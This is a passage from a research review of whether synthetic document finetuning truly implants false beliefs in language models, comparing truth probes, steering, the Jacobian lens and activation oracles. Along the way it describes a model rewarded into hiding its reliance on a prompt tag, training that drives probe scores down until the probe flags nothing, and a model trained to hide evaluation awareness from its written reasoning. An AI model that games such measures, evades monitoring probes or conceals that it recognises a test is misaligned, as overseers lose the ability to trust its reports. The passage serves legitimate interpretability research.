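This makes the chat results of Slocum and colleagues hard to interpret. The implanted belief rate was high even for the original Llama model. Something about the chats must have led the probe to rank the two versions wrongly, or to label them nearly at random. A general bias towards "true" would not explain the high rate, because the reference claim also has to read as false. The same fault would affect readings from the SDF models, and subtracting the original model's rate would correct for it only if it were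 equally strong in both.

The chats may be part of the problem, because some of the test statements may have combined the true claim with the false one. The example that Slocum and colleagues print names the inverse square law but gives the formula for the inverse cube law, though this could be a misprint.

### What the last token of an answer may track

For SDF, the most serious rival explanation is that the probe detects whether the given letter matches the answer the model would choose, as discussed earlier for two-option questions.

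Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a similar possibility in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They suggest the direction they first found may represent the behaviour the model treats as correct rather than factual truth. Post-training teaches models to answer factually, so the two normally coincide, but they differ when a user announces an "opposite day". To distinguish them, the researchers trained a second probe on data that also included opposite-day conversations labelled by the real facts.

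The improved probe's readings still reversed in longer conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B was given a prewritten script in which it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. It answered 78% of questions about chakras correctly before the conversation and none correctly afterwards, when the probe also scored the false answers above the true ones. On general science questions, accuracy was still 95% and the probe's readings were roughly unchanged.

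Implanting a claim with SDF produces a similar pattern, in which readings flip for one subject while the probe still works on ordinary facts, but here there was no training. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings switched back and forth with the side the model took. Reading a science-fiction story had much less effect. The researchers attribute the changed readings to role-play rather than a change in what the model knows or believes.

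SDF models answer the test questions without any such conversation, so nothing in the context prompts them to play a role. But fine-tuning might have taught them a permanent role, in which they speak as someone who thinks bakers use 450°F. Researchers could check for this by training a probe on many claims that models assert only because of a role or an instruction, labelled by whether the claims are actually true, and then applying it to SDF models. If the probe still labelled the 450°F claim true, ordinary forms of role-play would be a less likely explanation. This would not rule out every form, since in the conversation about chakras, a probe trained to ignore one kind of role-play still failed on another.

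### Steering as a test of use

The rival explanations all concern what a direction correlates with. Steering, which changes an activation along the direction, tests whether the model uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella, not a newspaper. If researchers push the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, the direction seems to function as a belief.

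The experiments of Marks and Tegmark described earlier were a simpler version of this test, in which the model only had to label a statement TRUE or FALSE. The table gives more of their results for mass-mean directions, on the same scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a full change of label):

| Text used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
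|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus negated statements | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first two rows are good evidence that models use these directions when they judge statements. The direction in the last row came from the difference between likely and unlikely text, with no labels for truth. It still moved false statements towards TRUE, nearly as well as the direction from cities did in the smaller model and better in the larger one, but it was much less effective at moving true statements towards FALSE. A direction can therefore make a model more likely to answer TRUE without representing truth, and an experiment that tests only one of these shifts could miss the difference.

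Schouten and colleagues came closer to testing how a belief affects other beliefs. In Llama 2 13B, they moved the activation of a premise towards "false" along the probe's direction, then measured the probe's reading for a later statement that followed from the premise. The reading fell by up to about ten percentage points, while readings for statements that the premise contradicted rose. So the direction plays some part in how the model draws conclusions from a text. But because they measured the effect along the same direction, the result does not show how much the model's answers would have changed.

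The effect of steering also depends on context. The DeepMind researchers found a direction at the token before the answer. Steering Gemma along it made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation, but made "No" more likely after the conversation about chakras. The effect did not reverse for questions about consciousness after the long conversation used with those questions.

The same method could test an implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues used their probes to classify activations, which does not show whether the use condition is met. A researcher could take the fine-tuned cake model, push its activations for the 450°F claim towards "false", and ask it to write code for a smart oven. If the code then set the oven to 350°F, the model would apparently be relying on the representation that the probe had classified as true. If the push changed only its direct answers about baking,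 it would be more likely that the model had just learned to assert the claim.

A failed attempt would be harder to interpret. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that directions specific to one subject steer models more effectively than general ones. The model might therefore rely on a representation of truth specific to baking, which a direction found using statements about companies and plants would barely affect. Applying the same push to a genuinely learned fact about baking, such as yeast's role in bread, would show whether the direction works for baking at all.

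### Attributing belief by behaviour

One can doubt the probes and still accept that models can have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the argument that a model trained only to predict the next word cannot keep track of truth. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people form true beliefs because doing so is useful. Keeping track of truth could also help a model predict text, so they treat whether models have beliefs as an open empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Philosophy of AI*, also reject the argument that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do.

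Another tradition defines belief in terms of behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Slocum and colleagues cite as an inspiration, held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it does. On this account, a model believes that bakers use 450°F if attributing that belief to it predicts its recipes, oven code and estimates of maintenance costs, even if no direction in its activations represents the claim.

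Herrmann and Levinstein are wary of relying on behaviour alone. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a model cannot receive the winnings and may not want them. A clever prompt cannot reveal what the model thinks independently of context either, because the prompt becomes part of the context. They also argued in 2024 that language models' behaviour was too limited, because they produced only text and did not plan over long periods. That last argument has weakened, since Slocum and colleagues have already given their models tools and realistic programming tasks, which produce much more behaviour to interpret than direct questions do.

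However, a model's behaviour may not point to a single belief. If models have a collection of belief-like tendencies, as the gravity model's inconsistent answers suggested, the question to ask is when that model acts as though the inverse cube law were true, not whether it really believes the law. A probe reading then describes one more tendency, measured in one kind of situation, and it can differ from the others without being wrong.

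Dennett's approach allows for degrees of belief, because assuming that a model believes a claim can predict its behaviour well in some situations and badly in others. Prompted models act on a claim until someone challenges it, while SDF models act on most of the plausible claims in nearly every test. That difference would justify attributing a stronger belief to the SDF models even if the standard probe gave the same reading for both.

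The hardest case for a behavioural account is a model that has learned to play a role permanently. If it asserted the claim, reasoned from it and defended it in every situation, it would be a believer by Dennett's test. Someone who thinks belief depends on an internal representation would want to know whether the model still relied on 350°F anywhere in its computation. Herrmann and Levinstein take the second approach because researchers can inspect a language model's activations and weights in a way they can't inspect a human brain. But a probe would settle the matter only if researchers showed that the model uses what the probe detects.

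## Whether other ways of reading activations agree with truth probes

Most truth probes depend on statements labelled true or false. If SDF makes a model represent 450°F as the correct temperature, a method that uses no such labels should give the same result. If SDF changes only what the model says, or some property that usually goes with truth, methods built on different assumptions are more likely to disagree.

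### From an activation to a list of words

The best-developed alternative is the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a model's last step. There the model multiplies its final-layer vector by a fixed matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A middle-layer activation isn't in the right form for U, because later layers still have to process it. The lens replaces those layers with a single matrix J, fitted separately for each middle layer:

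J = average of ∂(final-layer vector, at this token or a later one) / ∂(activation at this layer)

word scores = U · norm(J · a)

The derivative measures how much a small change in the activation would change the final vector, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the derivative over token positions and 1,000 prompts. In an invented example, a small push to an activation raises the score of "wrong" by 0.9 in a prompt about marking homework and by 0.1 in each of three other prompts, for an average of 0.3. Averaging preserves the activation's general effect on the score of "wrong" and reduces the influence of any one context.

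Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* illustrates the idea with a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens can be used to look for the unstated concept "spider" in the model's activations.

Apart from the rescaling, the lens scores each word by taking the dot product of the activation with a fixed direction, which is the same arithmetic a linear probe uses. But a truth probe's direction comes from labelled statements, while the lens's direction for "false" comes from how activations affect the model's output.

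Gurnee and colleagues found the Jacobian lens's output noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the next word. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token and misses most of what an activation represents. It may also not suit every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares it with the older logit lens, which applies U directly to the middle activation. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, though these models are far smaller and older than those used in SDF research.

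### Counting words for falsehood

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger used the lens to ask whether a model registers a claim as false. They fitted it to Qwen3-8B on only 24 short texts. At each token and layer they took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted those on a list of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The list has 15 English and 35 Chinese words, because the lens returns both languages for Qwen. They called the average count the falsity readout:

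falsity readout = (falsity words in all the top-ten lists) / (number of lists)

They used SDF to implant 25 false claims, each in its own copy of the model, with 10,000 documents per claim. To test a model, they put a claim inside a tag in the system prompt and took the readout where the tag closes, because that is the first point at which the model has read the whole claim. The figures below are averages over layers 16 to 28 of 36. The last two rows are for a different model, described later.

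| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF | False, implanted in this model | 0.006 |
| SDF | False, implanted in another model | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept any tagged claim | False, absent from training | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept any tagged claim | True | 0.010 |

A readout of 0.534 means roughly one falsity word in every two lists, and 0.006 means one in about 170. By this measure, an SDF model treats its implanted claim as the original model treats a true one. Falsity words still appear for other false claims, so SDF did not stop the lens from working. It may have made the lens less sensitive, since the readout for those claims is 0.324, about 40% below the original model's 0.534.

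Sutradhar and Roger found a similar pattern when they averaged over the tokens of an answer. However, when a model would have rejected the claim, they gave it another model's answer accepting the claim, and it might produce falsity words only because the text is unlike what it would write. The readout at the end of the tag avoids this problem because no model has started answering yet.

The lens and the truth probes appear to give different results for egregious claims. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the most egregious claims failed the standard probe. Sutradhar and Roger's bank of false claims is balanced across the four plausibility categories and includes egregious claims, such as that light travels more slowly than sound. If a quarter of the 25 implanted claims were egregious, their average readout could be no higher than 0.024, because the readout is a count and cannot be negative.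 That is far below the 0.324 for claims the models had not trained on. Perhaps the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model absorbed egregious claims more completely than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did, or perhaps a model can stop producing falsity words for a claim without representing it as true.

### What a lack of falsity words can mean

A truth probe can score a claim as true or as false, so it can provide evidence either way. The falsity readout is close to zero for true claims, so it would not distinguish a model that represents a claim as true from one that has not assessed it at all.

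Sutradhar and Roger's word list also has no words for fiction, pretence or supposition. Gurnee and colleagues report that when a Claude model plays another character, the lens shows it marking its responses as fictional. If an SDF model represented the cake claim as a role or a hypothetical, as two of the explanations discussed earlier suggest, the readout would not detect that.

A more basic difficulty is that the lens detects what a model is disposed to say. Training on forty thousand documents that treat 450°F as standard makes a model less likely to call that temperature wrong, whether or not anything else changes. A model that has only learned to assert the claim should therefore also give a low readout, if that habit includes never calling the claim false.

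Gurnee and colleagues give a reason to think such a change could affect more than what the model says. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted, and the model behaved somewhat better. Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement. So training a model on what it would say can change the representations it reasons with. The same may happen in SDF. If so, a habit of asserting a belief would be harder to separate from a changed world model than the two definitions imply.

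### A model that accepts whatever the tag contains

The last two rows of the table come from the tag method described earlier, which Sutradhar and Roger call prompt-conditioned SDF. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on nearly 500,000 documents about 1,025 facts. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They then tested the model on false claims that were not in this training, and the readout was almost the same as for true ones.

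They also put simple false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection in the system prompt, with and without the tag. In the original model, the readout was 1.46 with the tag and 1.74 without it. In the trained models, it was at most 0.01 with the tag and 0.31 to 0.34 without it. Training therefore lowered the readout by about 80% even without the tag. This suggests that training weakened the models' response to false statements in system prompts in general, and the tag removed nearly all of what remained. The models may have learned to believe tagged statements, or just to stop checking them.

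Sutradhar and Roger tested whether the readout predicts behaviour by running four conversations about each of 80 false claims. A simulated user told the model twice that it was wrong, and they recorded how often the model still asserted the claim.

| Model | Still asserts the claim | Rank correlation with readout | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | Too few cases | – |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 47% | +0.03 | −0.20 to +0.26 |
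| The same, with reinforcement learning | 55% | −0.37 | −0.53 to −0.16 |

Across the three models, a lower readout goes with greater persistence. Within the prompt-conditioned model, the readout does not predict which claims persist. After reinforcement learning, the model more often gave up claims with more falsity words, as one would expect if the readout measured disbelief. A claim that this model never held on to had a 79% chance of a higher readout than one it did hold on to, compared with 47% before reinforcement learning. Within a single model, the relationship appears only in the one whose training came closest to the measurements, which is a reason for caution.

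### Rewarding a model for appearing to believe

Sutradhar and Roger added the reinforcement learning because the prompt-conditioned model sometimes cited the tag, with phrases such as "the provided facts state that". A response received a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the system prompt, even in its reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

This is nearly the definition of belief rate, their main behavioural measure. They warn that the model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than it did before, and that training against one of their measures makes the evaluations harder to trust. In an extreme example, a discarded run with a higher learning rate, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing on every response and its belief rate reached 1.0.

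The lens played no part in the reward, so it should be less affected. It isn't fully independent, because responses that rejected the claim also received no reward, which discouraged the model from calling a tagged claim false. But the readout was already close to zero before this stage, so the reward cannot explain the low figure in the table.

### Representation drift

A reading can also change because fine-tuning has rearranged the activations, with no change in what the model believes. This is representation drift. A simple version of it turns and shifts every activation:

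a′ = Ra + t

A probe fitted beforehand then gives the score

w·a′ + b = w·Ra + w·t + b

The shift t adds the same amount, w·t, to every statement's probe score. This can flip the probe's labels, but it doesn't affect measures based on the gap between scores, such as the "surviving belief" measure of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. The rotation R can affect those measures because it can shrink the gap.

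Both kinds of change occur. Sturgeon and colleagues found only a shift when they moved a probe from plain text to the chat format, so they report gaps rather than absolute scores. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers trained a model to avoid setting off a probe for harmful text. When they kept the probe fixed, scores for harmful and harmless text both fell until the probe flagged nothing, although the two remained separable. When they refitted the probe during training, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees.

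Drift is a particular danger for the falsity readout because a lens that stops working shows no falsity words, which is the same result it would give if the model believed the implanted claim. A truth probe that stops working will usually give scattered labels instead, which keep the implanted belief rate low.

A probe fitted to the edited model, like that of Slocum and colleagues, avoids drift but may pick up a signal for the model's new preferred answer. Sutradhar and Roger used the original model's lens throughout, then fitted a new lens to each trained model as a check and got the same results. At the end of the tag, the readouts for false and true claims differed by at most 0.004 in every trained model. Fitting a lens requires no labels, so refitting can't train it to favour particular answers, but the new lens will still reflect whatever the model has learned to output.

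This check makes it unlikely that an outdated lens explains the result. It doesn't rule out that the model responds less strongly to falsehood in general, which would show up through any lens. This is plausible because SDF can also blur a model's distinction between real and invented things.

Tools for reading activations sometimes, but not always, keep working after the model or prompt changes. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), tools trained on a base model often still work on its chat version, with exceptions. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe that scored 0.77 to 0.83 on activations from the original prompt scored only 0.16 to 0.73 after researchers adapted the prompt to the task. Adding meaningless padding of the same length lowered the scores by a similar amount, so a drop in a probe's score doesn't by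 itself show that a model has learned anything.

Nutter and colleagues propose a training method, grafting, that could reduce this problem. It trains the added weights on the model as it was before post-training, then adds them to the finished model. A probe fitted to the original Qwen3-14B ranked statements about real and fictional things correctly 75% of the time in grafted models, compared with 65% after ordinary SDF. Grafting implanted false claims nearly as strongly, scoring 82 out of 100 compared with 93 for ordinary SDF. If drift or general damage produces the low falsity readouts, those readouts should be higher in grafted models.

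### Comparisons on the same model

The lens and probe results for implanted claims come from different models and different claims, so they cannot show whether the two methods agree case by case. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) makes that comparison for ordinary errors, using 29 cases in which Minerva-7B gave a false answer. The lens detected the truth in 25 of them, and a linear truth probe on the same layers detected it in 14. At a layer where the probe worked better, it detected the truth in 18, and the difference from the lens was no longer statistically significant. Some apparent disagreement between methods may therefore come from the choice of layer.

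Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, compared three methods on a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained partly by SDF. The documents described an invented company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. Qwen learned to do this, and further training removed most mentions of testing from its written reasoning. The symbol then served as a label for whether the model had recognised a test.

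The researchers fitted linear probes, Jacobian lenses and an activation oracle (a second language model trained to answer questions about activations) to the original model. They then tried to predict whether a response would have the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason. The table gives the chance that the best version of each method ranked a response with the symbol above one without it, where guessing gives 50%.

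| Test questions | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 79% | 82% | 56% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| EvalAwareBench | 51% | 66% | 70% |
| Triggers | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| Median | 66% | 72% | 63% |

No method was reliable, and a different one performed best on each of the first three sets. The high figures for BBH mean little, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol 97% of the time. Recognising a test differs from representing a claim as true, but the results show that methods that work in some settings can disagree after SDF.

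### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) came close to testing implanted claims. They fine-tuned models on biographies of and interviews with 100 made-up people, using 500 texts per person. They then gave an oracle only the activations from "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked it for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. The oracle, which was trained on the model before this fine-tuning, answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

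An oracle can therefore recover some content that fine-tuning put into a model. But the biographies did not contradict anything the models had already learned, and the questions were about what the facts were, not whether the models represented them as true. Researchers could test the latter, since the oracle's training already includes the question "Is this statement true?", but nobody appears to have published such a test on an implanted false claim.

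An activation oracle's answers would need careful checking. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples, and their stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether they were right. Training a new oracle on the edited model might not help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that were trained on a fine-tuned model's activations and miss particular concepts.

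Natural language autoencoders need no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training minimises

error = |a − rebuilt(description(a))|²

They applied the method to a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained partly on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study supposedly catalogued 52 biases in the reward models used to train chatbots. The descriptions sometimes named the study, even for prompts unrelated to it. This worked at a layer just before the middle of the model, but an autoencoder trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model produced no terms for reward-model bias. As with the biographies, the experiment shows that the model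 stores and retrieves the implanted material, but not whether it represents the material as true.

The training objective may also be poorly suited to that question. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that as few as 2% of the specific claims in one autoencoder's descriptions affected how well the activation could be rebuilt. Replacing a claim with a false one often made no difference. A description that calls 450°F "the correct temperature" might therefore score no better than one that calls it "a common mistake". Dingeto proposes checking such claims against a probe, but then the autoencoder no longer provides independent evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses more targeted tests, including whether descriptions reveal that a hint has misled a model, and reports that long training can make some of these abilities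 worse.

### What would settle the disagreement

Researchers need to show that the lens can detect when a model asserts a claim it represents as false before they can treat the absence of falsity words as evidence of belief. The instructed-false models of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues would be good for testing this, particularly those with a large surviving belief. If the lens showed falsity words when these models stated the false claim, but not when SDF models stated the same claim, the low readout after SDF would be strong evidence of belief. If it showed none in either case, the readout would measure only what the model had learned to say.

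Another test uses the reference claim that bakers use 350°F. A model that has replaced 350°F with 450°F should produce falsity words when it reads this claim. A broken lens or a general loss of sensitivity could not cause that, but a trained habit of contradicting the old temperature might.

To rule out such a habit, researchers would need to intervene on the model, as in the oven-code steering test proposed earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have shown a way to steer without a truth probe's direction. They edited a description so that a rewarded choice became a penalised one, rebuilt the activation from the edited description, and used the difference to steer the model. This often changed the model's choice. Researchers could edit a description of the cake claim in the same way, from "standard" to "mistaken". If the oven code then changed, and the lens and a refitted probe also classified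 both temperatures as the training intended, it would be hard to argue that SDF had only taught the model to assert the claim. If the lens showed nothing unusual while an adversarial probe still picked out the claim as false, the model would retain the information that the claim is false in a form it is not disposed to express. That would favour the view that implanted claims are a distinct kind.

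## How far the change spreads to other claims

The readings compared so far cover only the implanted claim, but the views also differ on how the model's representations of other claims should change. If its world model has changed, its representations of claims that depend on the baking temperature should shift too, while those of unrelated claims should stay the same. If it has only learned to assert the implanted claim, no other representations should shift.

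The rules of probability give the size of the shift to expect. Let R be the implanted claim and B a claim that depends on it, such as that bakery ovens wear out quickly. Then

P(B) = P(B | R) P(R) + P(B | not R) P(not R)

If training raises P(R) without altering the two conditional probabilities,

change in P(B) = change in P(R) × [P(B | R) − P(B | not R)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of ovens wearing out quickly (B) is 0.7 if bakers use 450°F (R) and 0.3 if they don't. Raising P(R) from 0.1 to 0.9 should then raise P(B) by 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.32 and lower P(not B) by the same amount. The probability of a claim about sloths should stay the same, because it doesn't depend on whether bakers use 450°F.

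### Probing the neighbours of three false claims

Vella Zarb tested roughly these predictions in *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, using Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The training documents came from earlier SDF research and covered three egregious claims: the cake claim (40,000 documents), the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024 (60,000), and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where in the world they are calculated (80,000). Zarb trained a separate copy of each model on each claim.

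The measurements came from a mass-mean probe at the middle layer, built from statements about Spanish vocabulary and their negations. On the 8B model, the probe averaged 93.5% accuracy on other kinds of simple statement. For each implanted claim, Vella Zarb had a language model write 20 downstream claims, 20 negations of such claims and 20 unrelated controls. The implanted claim should make a downstream claim more likely without proving it. For the dwarf planet claim, one downstream claim is that school science curricula were updated in 2025, and one control is that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins.

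The table gives the probe's average scores before and after training, where 1 means "true".

| Model and implanted claim | Implanted claim | Downstream claims | Negated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cake | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| 3B, mathematics | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| 8B, cake | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
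| 8B, dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| 8B, mathematics | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The cake claim in the 8B model is the clearest case of a change that did not spread. Its score rose by 0.38, while the scores of the downstream claims fell by 0.02. If the downstream claims were even 0.3 more likely when the cake claim is true than when it is false, their scores should have risen by about 0.11. Perhaps the language model wrote downstream claims that hardly depend on oven temperature, but the smaller model's scores for the cake set rose by 0.27, so the downstream claims have some connection to the cake claim.

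The final score of 0.47 is just below the point where the probe would label the claim true. This is consistent with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose most egregious claims failed their standard probe. The model may treat the claim as something between true and false, but a probe that is bad at separating true baking statements from false ones could equally produce this score. Vella Zarb reports no score for 350°F, so it is unclear whether the two temperatures now score about the same or the true one still scores much higher.

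The mathematics claim behaved much more like a changed belief. In the 8B model, it rose by 0.54, its downstream claims rose by 0.16, and their negations fell by 0.26. A general push towards "true" cannot explain this pattern, because it would have raised the negations as well.

The dwarf planet claim is a weak test of how far the change spreads, because the probe scored it as probably true before any training. Its score rose by only 0.05 in one model and 0.09 in the other, and under the formula the downstream claims can rise by no more than that.

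The mathematics result may also be unreliable. The probe gave the claim 0.40 before training, and it is hard to believe that an 8-billion-parameter model was nearly undecided about whether sums depend on location. The probe's scores for a claim and its negation should also add up to about 1, but for mathematics in the 3B model they added up to 1.23 before training. The formula treats these scores as probabilities even though they are rough.

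A more serious problem is that the training documents may state the downstream claims outright, since SDF documents elaborate on the consequences of the invented world. The model would then have learned those claims directly instead of inferring them from the implanted one. Vella Zarb removed statements that only restated the implanted claim, which would not catch a consequence that appeared in the documents. The mathematics claim had twice as many documents as the cake claim, so its consequences had more chances to appear.

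The 3B model's downstream scores rose for all three claims, but its scores for the unrelated controls changed as well. In the 8B model, the control scores mostly stayed the same and the change spread less. The wider spread in the smaller model is therefore partly due to imprecision.

Vella Zarb also found that neighbouring claims with extreme scores were no harder to move than others. Downstream claims that started low rose the most, and those that started high fell the most (the rank correlation between starting score and shift was −0.67, and −0.39 for the negated claims). Some of this would happen anyway, because a score near 1 has little room to rise and noisy scores tend to move towards the average when measured again. But the controls showed no such trend, which suggests that training disrupted the model's representation of the subject in particular.

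### The blurring of true and false

Neither account predicts any change in how the model represents plain facts about other subjects, such as the location of the Great Wall of China. Vella Zarb measured the probe's average scores for 40 simple statements of this kind and found that SDF brought the true and false ones closer together. For the 8B model (the differences are rounded separately):

| Further training | Examples | True statements | False statements | Difference |
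|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Cake claim | 40,000 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Dwarf planet claim | 60,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics claim | 80,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Neutral dialogues | 80,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant conversations | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics without false claims (OpenR1-Math) | 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

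Refitting the probe after training gave the same result, so representation drift is not the cause. The original and refitted probe directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

Vella Zarb concludes that exposure to false facts in particular makes truth harder to separate, because the two sets of conversations did no damage. The last row counts against this, since ordinary mathematics lowered the difference to 0.75, more than the cake documents did, without any planted falsehood. Among the three false claims, the loss also grows with the number of documents, so the amount of training, or how much the training text differs from ordinary text, might explain the loss as well as falsity does. The missing control is a model trained on synthetic documents about a true claim. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true claims for their adversarial test, but the same model also received 20 false ones.

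The loss in the 8B model came from lower scores for true statements, while scores for false ones barely changed. In the 3B model, true statements stayed between 0.92 and 0.96, while false ones rose from 0.08 to as much as 0.18. A downstream claim in the 3B model could therefore score somewhat higher simply because false statements in general did.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers. Probe readings became less clear, though the models' multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth. On 50 neutral questions, the models' activations also shifted along directions for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and the shift was larger when the training answers were more wrong.

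### Telling real things from invented ones

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* provides a larger sample of SDF models. Sutradhar and Roger gave their 25 single-claim models a test devised by Nutter and colleagues. The test asks whether a named thing is real or fictional, begins the answer with "It is", and compares the probabilities of the next word:

p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

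Each p is an average over three wordings and three system prompts. Each of 24 invented things was paired with a real thing of the same type, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine and the "Ondari River" with the Irrawaddy. Separation is the average p for the real things minus the average for the invented ones. A second set replaced the invented names with names from famous fiction, such as Hogwarts.

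| Model | p, real things | p, invented things | Separation | Separation, famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| SDF on one claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.925 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.985 |

After training on a single false claim, the models gave the invented things about a one-in-three chance of being real, up from less than one in a hundred, even though the names have no special connection to the implanted claims. Scores for real things stayed the same, and those for famous fiction changed little, so the damage is concentrated among things the model knows nothing about.

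One plausible cause is that synthetic documents are full of confident references to people, institutions and studies that do not exist. A model trained to predict such text may learn to treat unfamiliar names as referring to real things. In a sense, this changes the model's beliefs about the world, but the change doesn't follow from the implanted claim that 450°F is the right temperature for a cake.

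The last row shows that the amount of false text cannot be the whole explanation. Sutradhar and Roger trained the prompt-conditioned model on nearly 50 times as many documents as each single-claim model, yet it kept more of the distinction. The tag on each document may have let the model confine what it learned to tagged text. The ordinary instructions in the mixture, paired with the original model's answers, may also have helped.

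This test measures the model's choice of words rather than the output of a truth probe, and the two may not change together. For example, when Nutter and colleagues probed Qwen3-14B after SDF, most of the loss came from lower scores for real things.

### Repeated falsehoods in continued pretraining

The narrowest kind of spread is from one wording of a claim to another. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied this in *Layer of Truth*, using continual pretraining, where developers update a model by training it further on new text. They took 52 well-known facts, gave each a believable false answer (hockey players hit a ball, not a puck), and wrote both versions as encyclopedia entries, news, forum posts, academic prose and social media posts. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures with different shares of false text.

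When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 21% to 28% of the time. At 50%, most of them gave it more than 60% of the time, and at 90% or above, the rate was between 79% and 91%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The 3B model was the most resistant, and the 7B model had the highest rate of false answers when nearly all the text was false.

Ambiguous answers became rarer as the share of false text grew. In the 3B model, they fell from 35% to 15%. Churina and colleagues take this to mean that the false claim overwrites the original representation instead of leaving the model confused. The answers alone can't show that, because a model that had learned to assert the false claim reliably would give clear answers even if the original representation remained.

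In their test of different wordings for the hockey question, a fill-in-the-blank prompt and a request for structured output already produced the false answer at 10% false text. A multiple-choice question didn't produce it until 90%, and a direct question didn't until 100%. Between those points, the same model says "puck" or "ball" depending on how someone asks, which fits neither a replaced belief nor a preserved one. The false answers sometimes also copied the style of the training text, as in "now I'm obsessed with that little rubber ball", so the model had evidently learned, at least in part, to continue that kind of text.

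To look inside the models, Churina and colleagues used the logit lens. At each layer they measured how far the last token of the question pointed towards the first token of the right answer instead of the wrong one. They compared a checkpoint from early in training with a late one and describe two patterns:

- For the horse-like animal with black and white stripes, both versions lean towards "zebra" for the first nine layers. Then the late version turns to "okapi".
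- For the fastest animal, both favour "cheetah" at the start. The late version loses that preference only from about layer 26.

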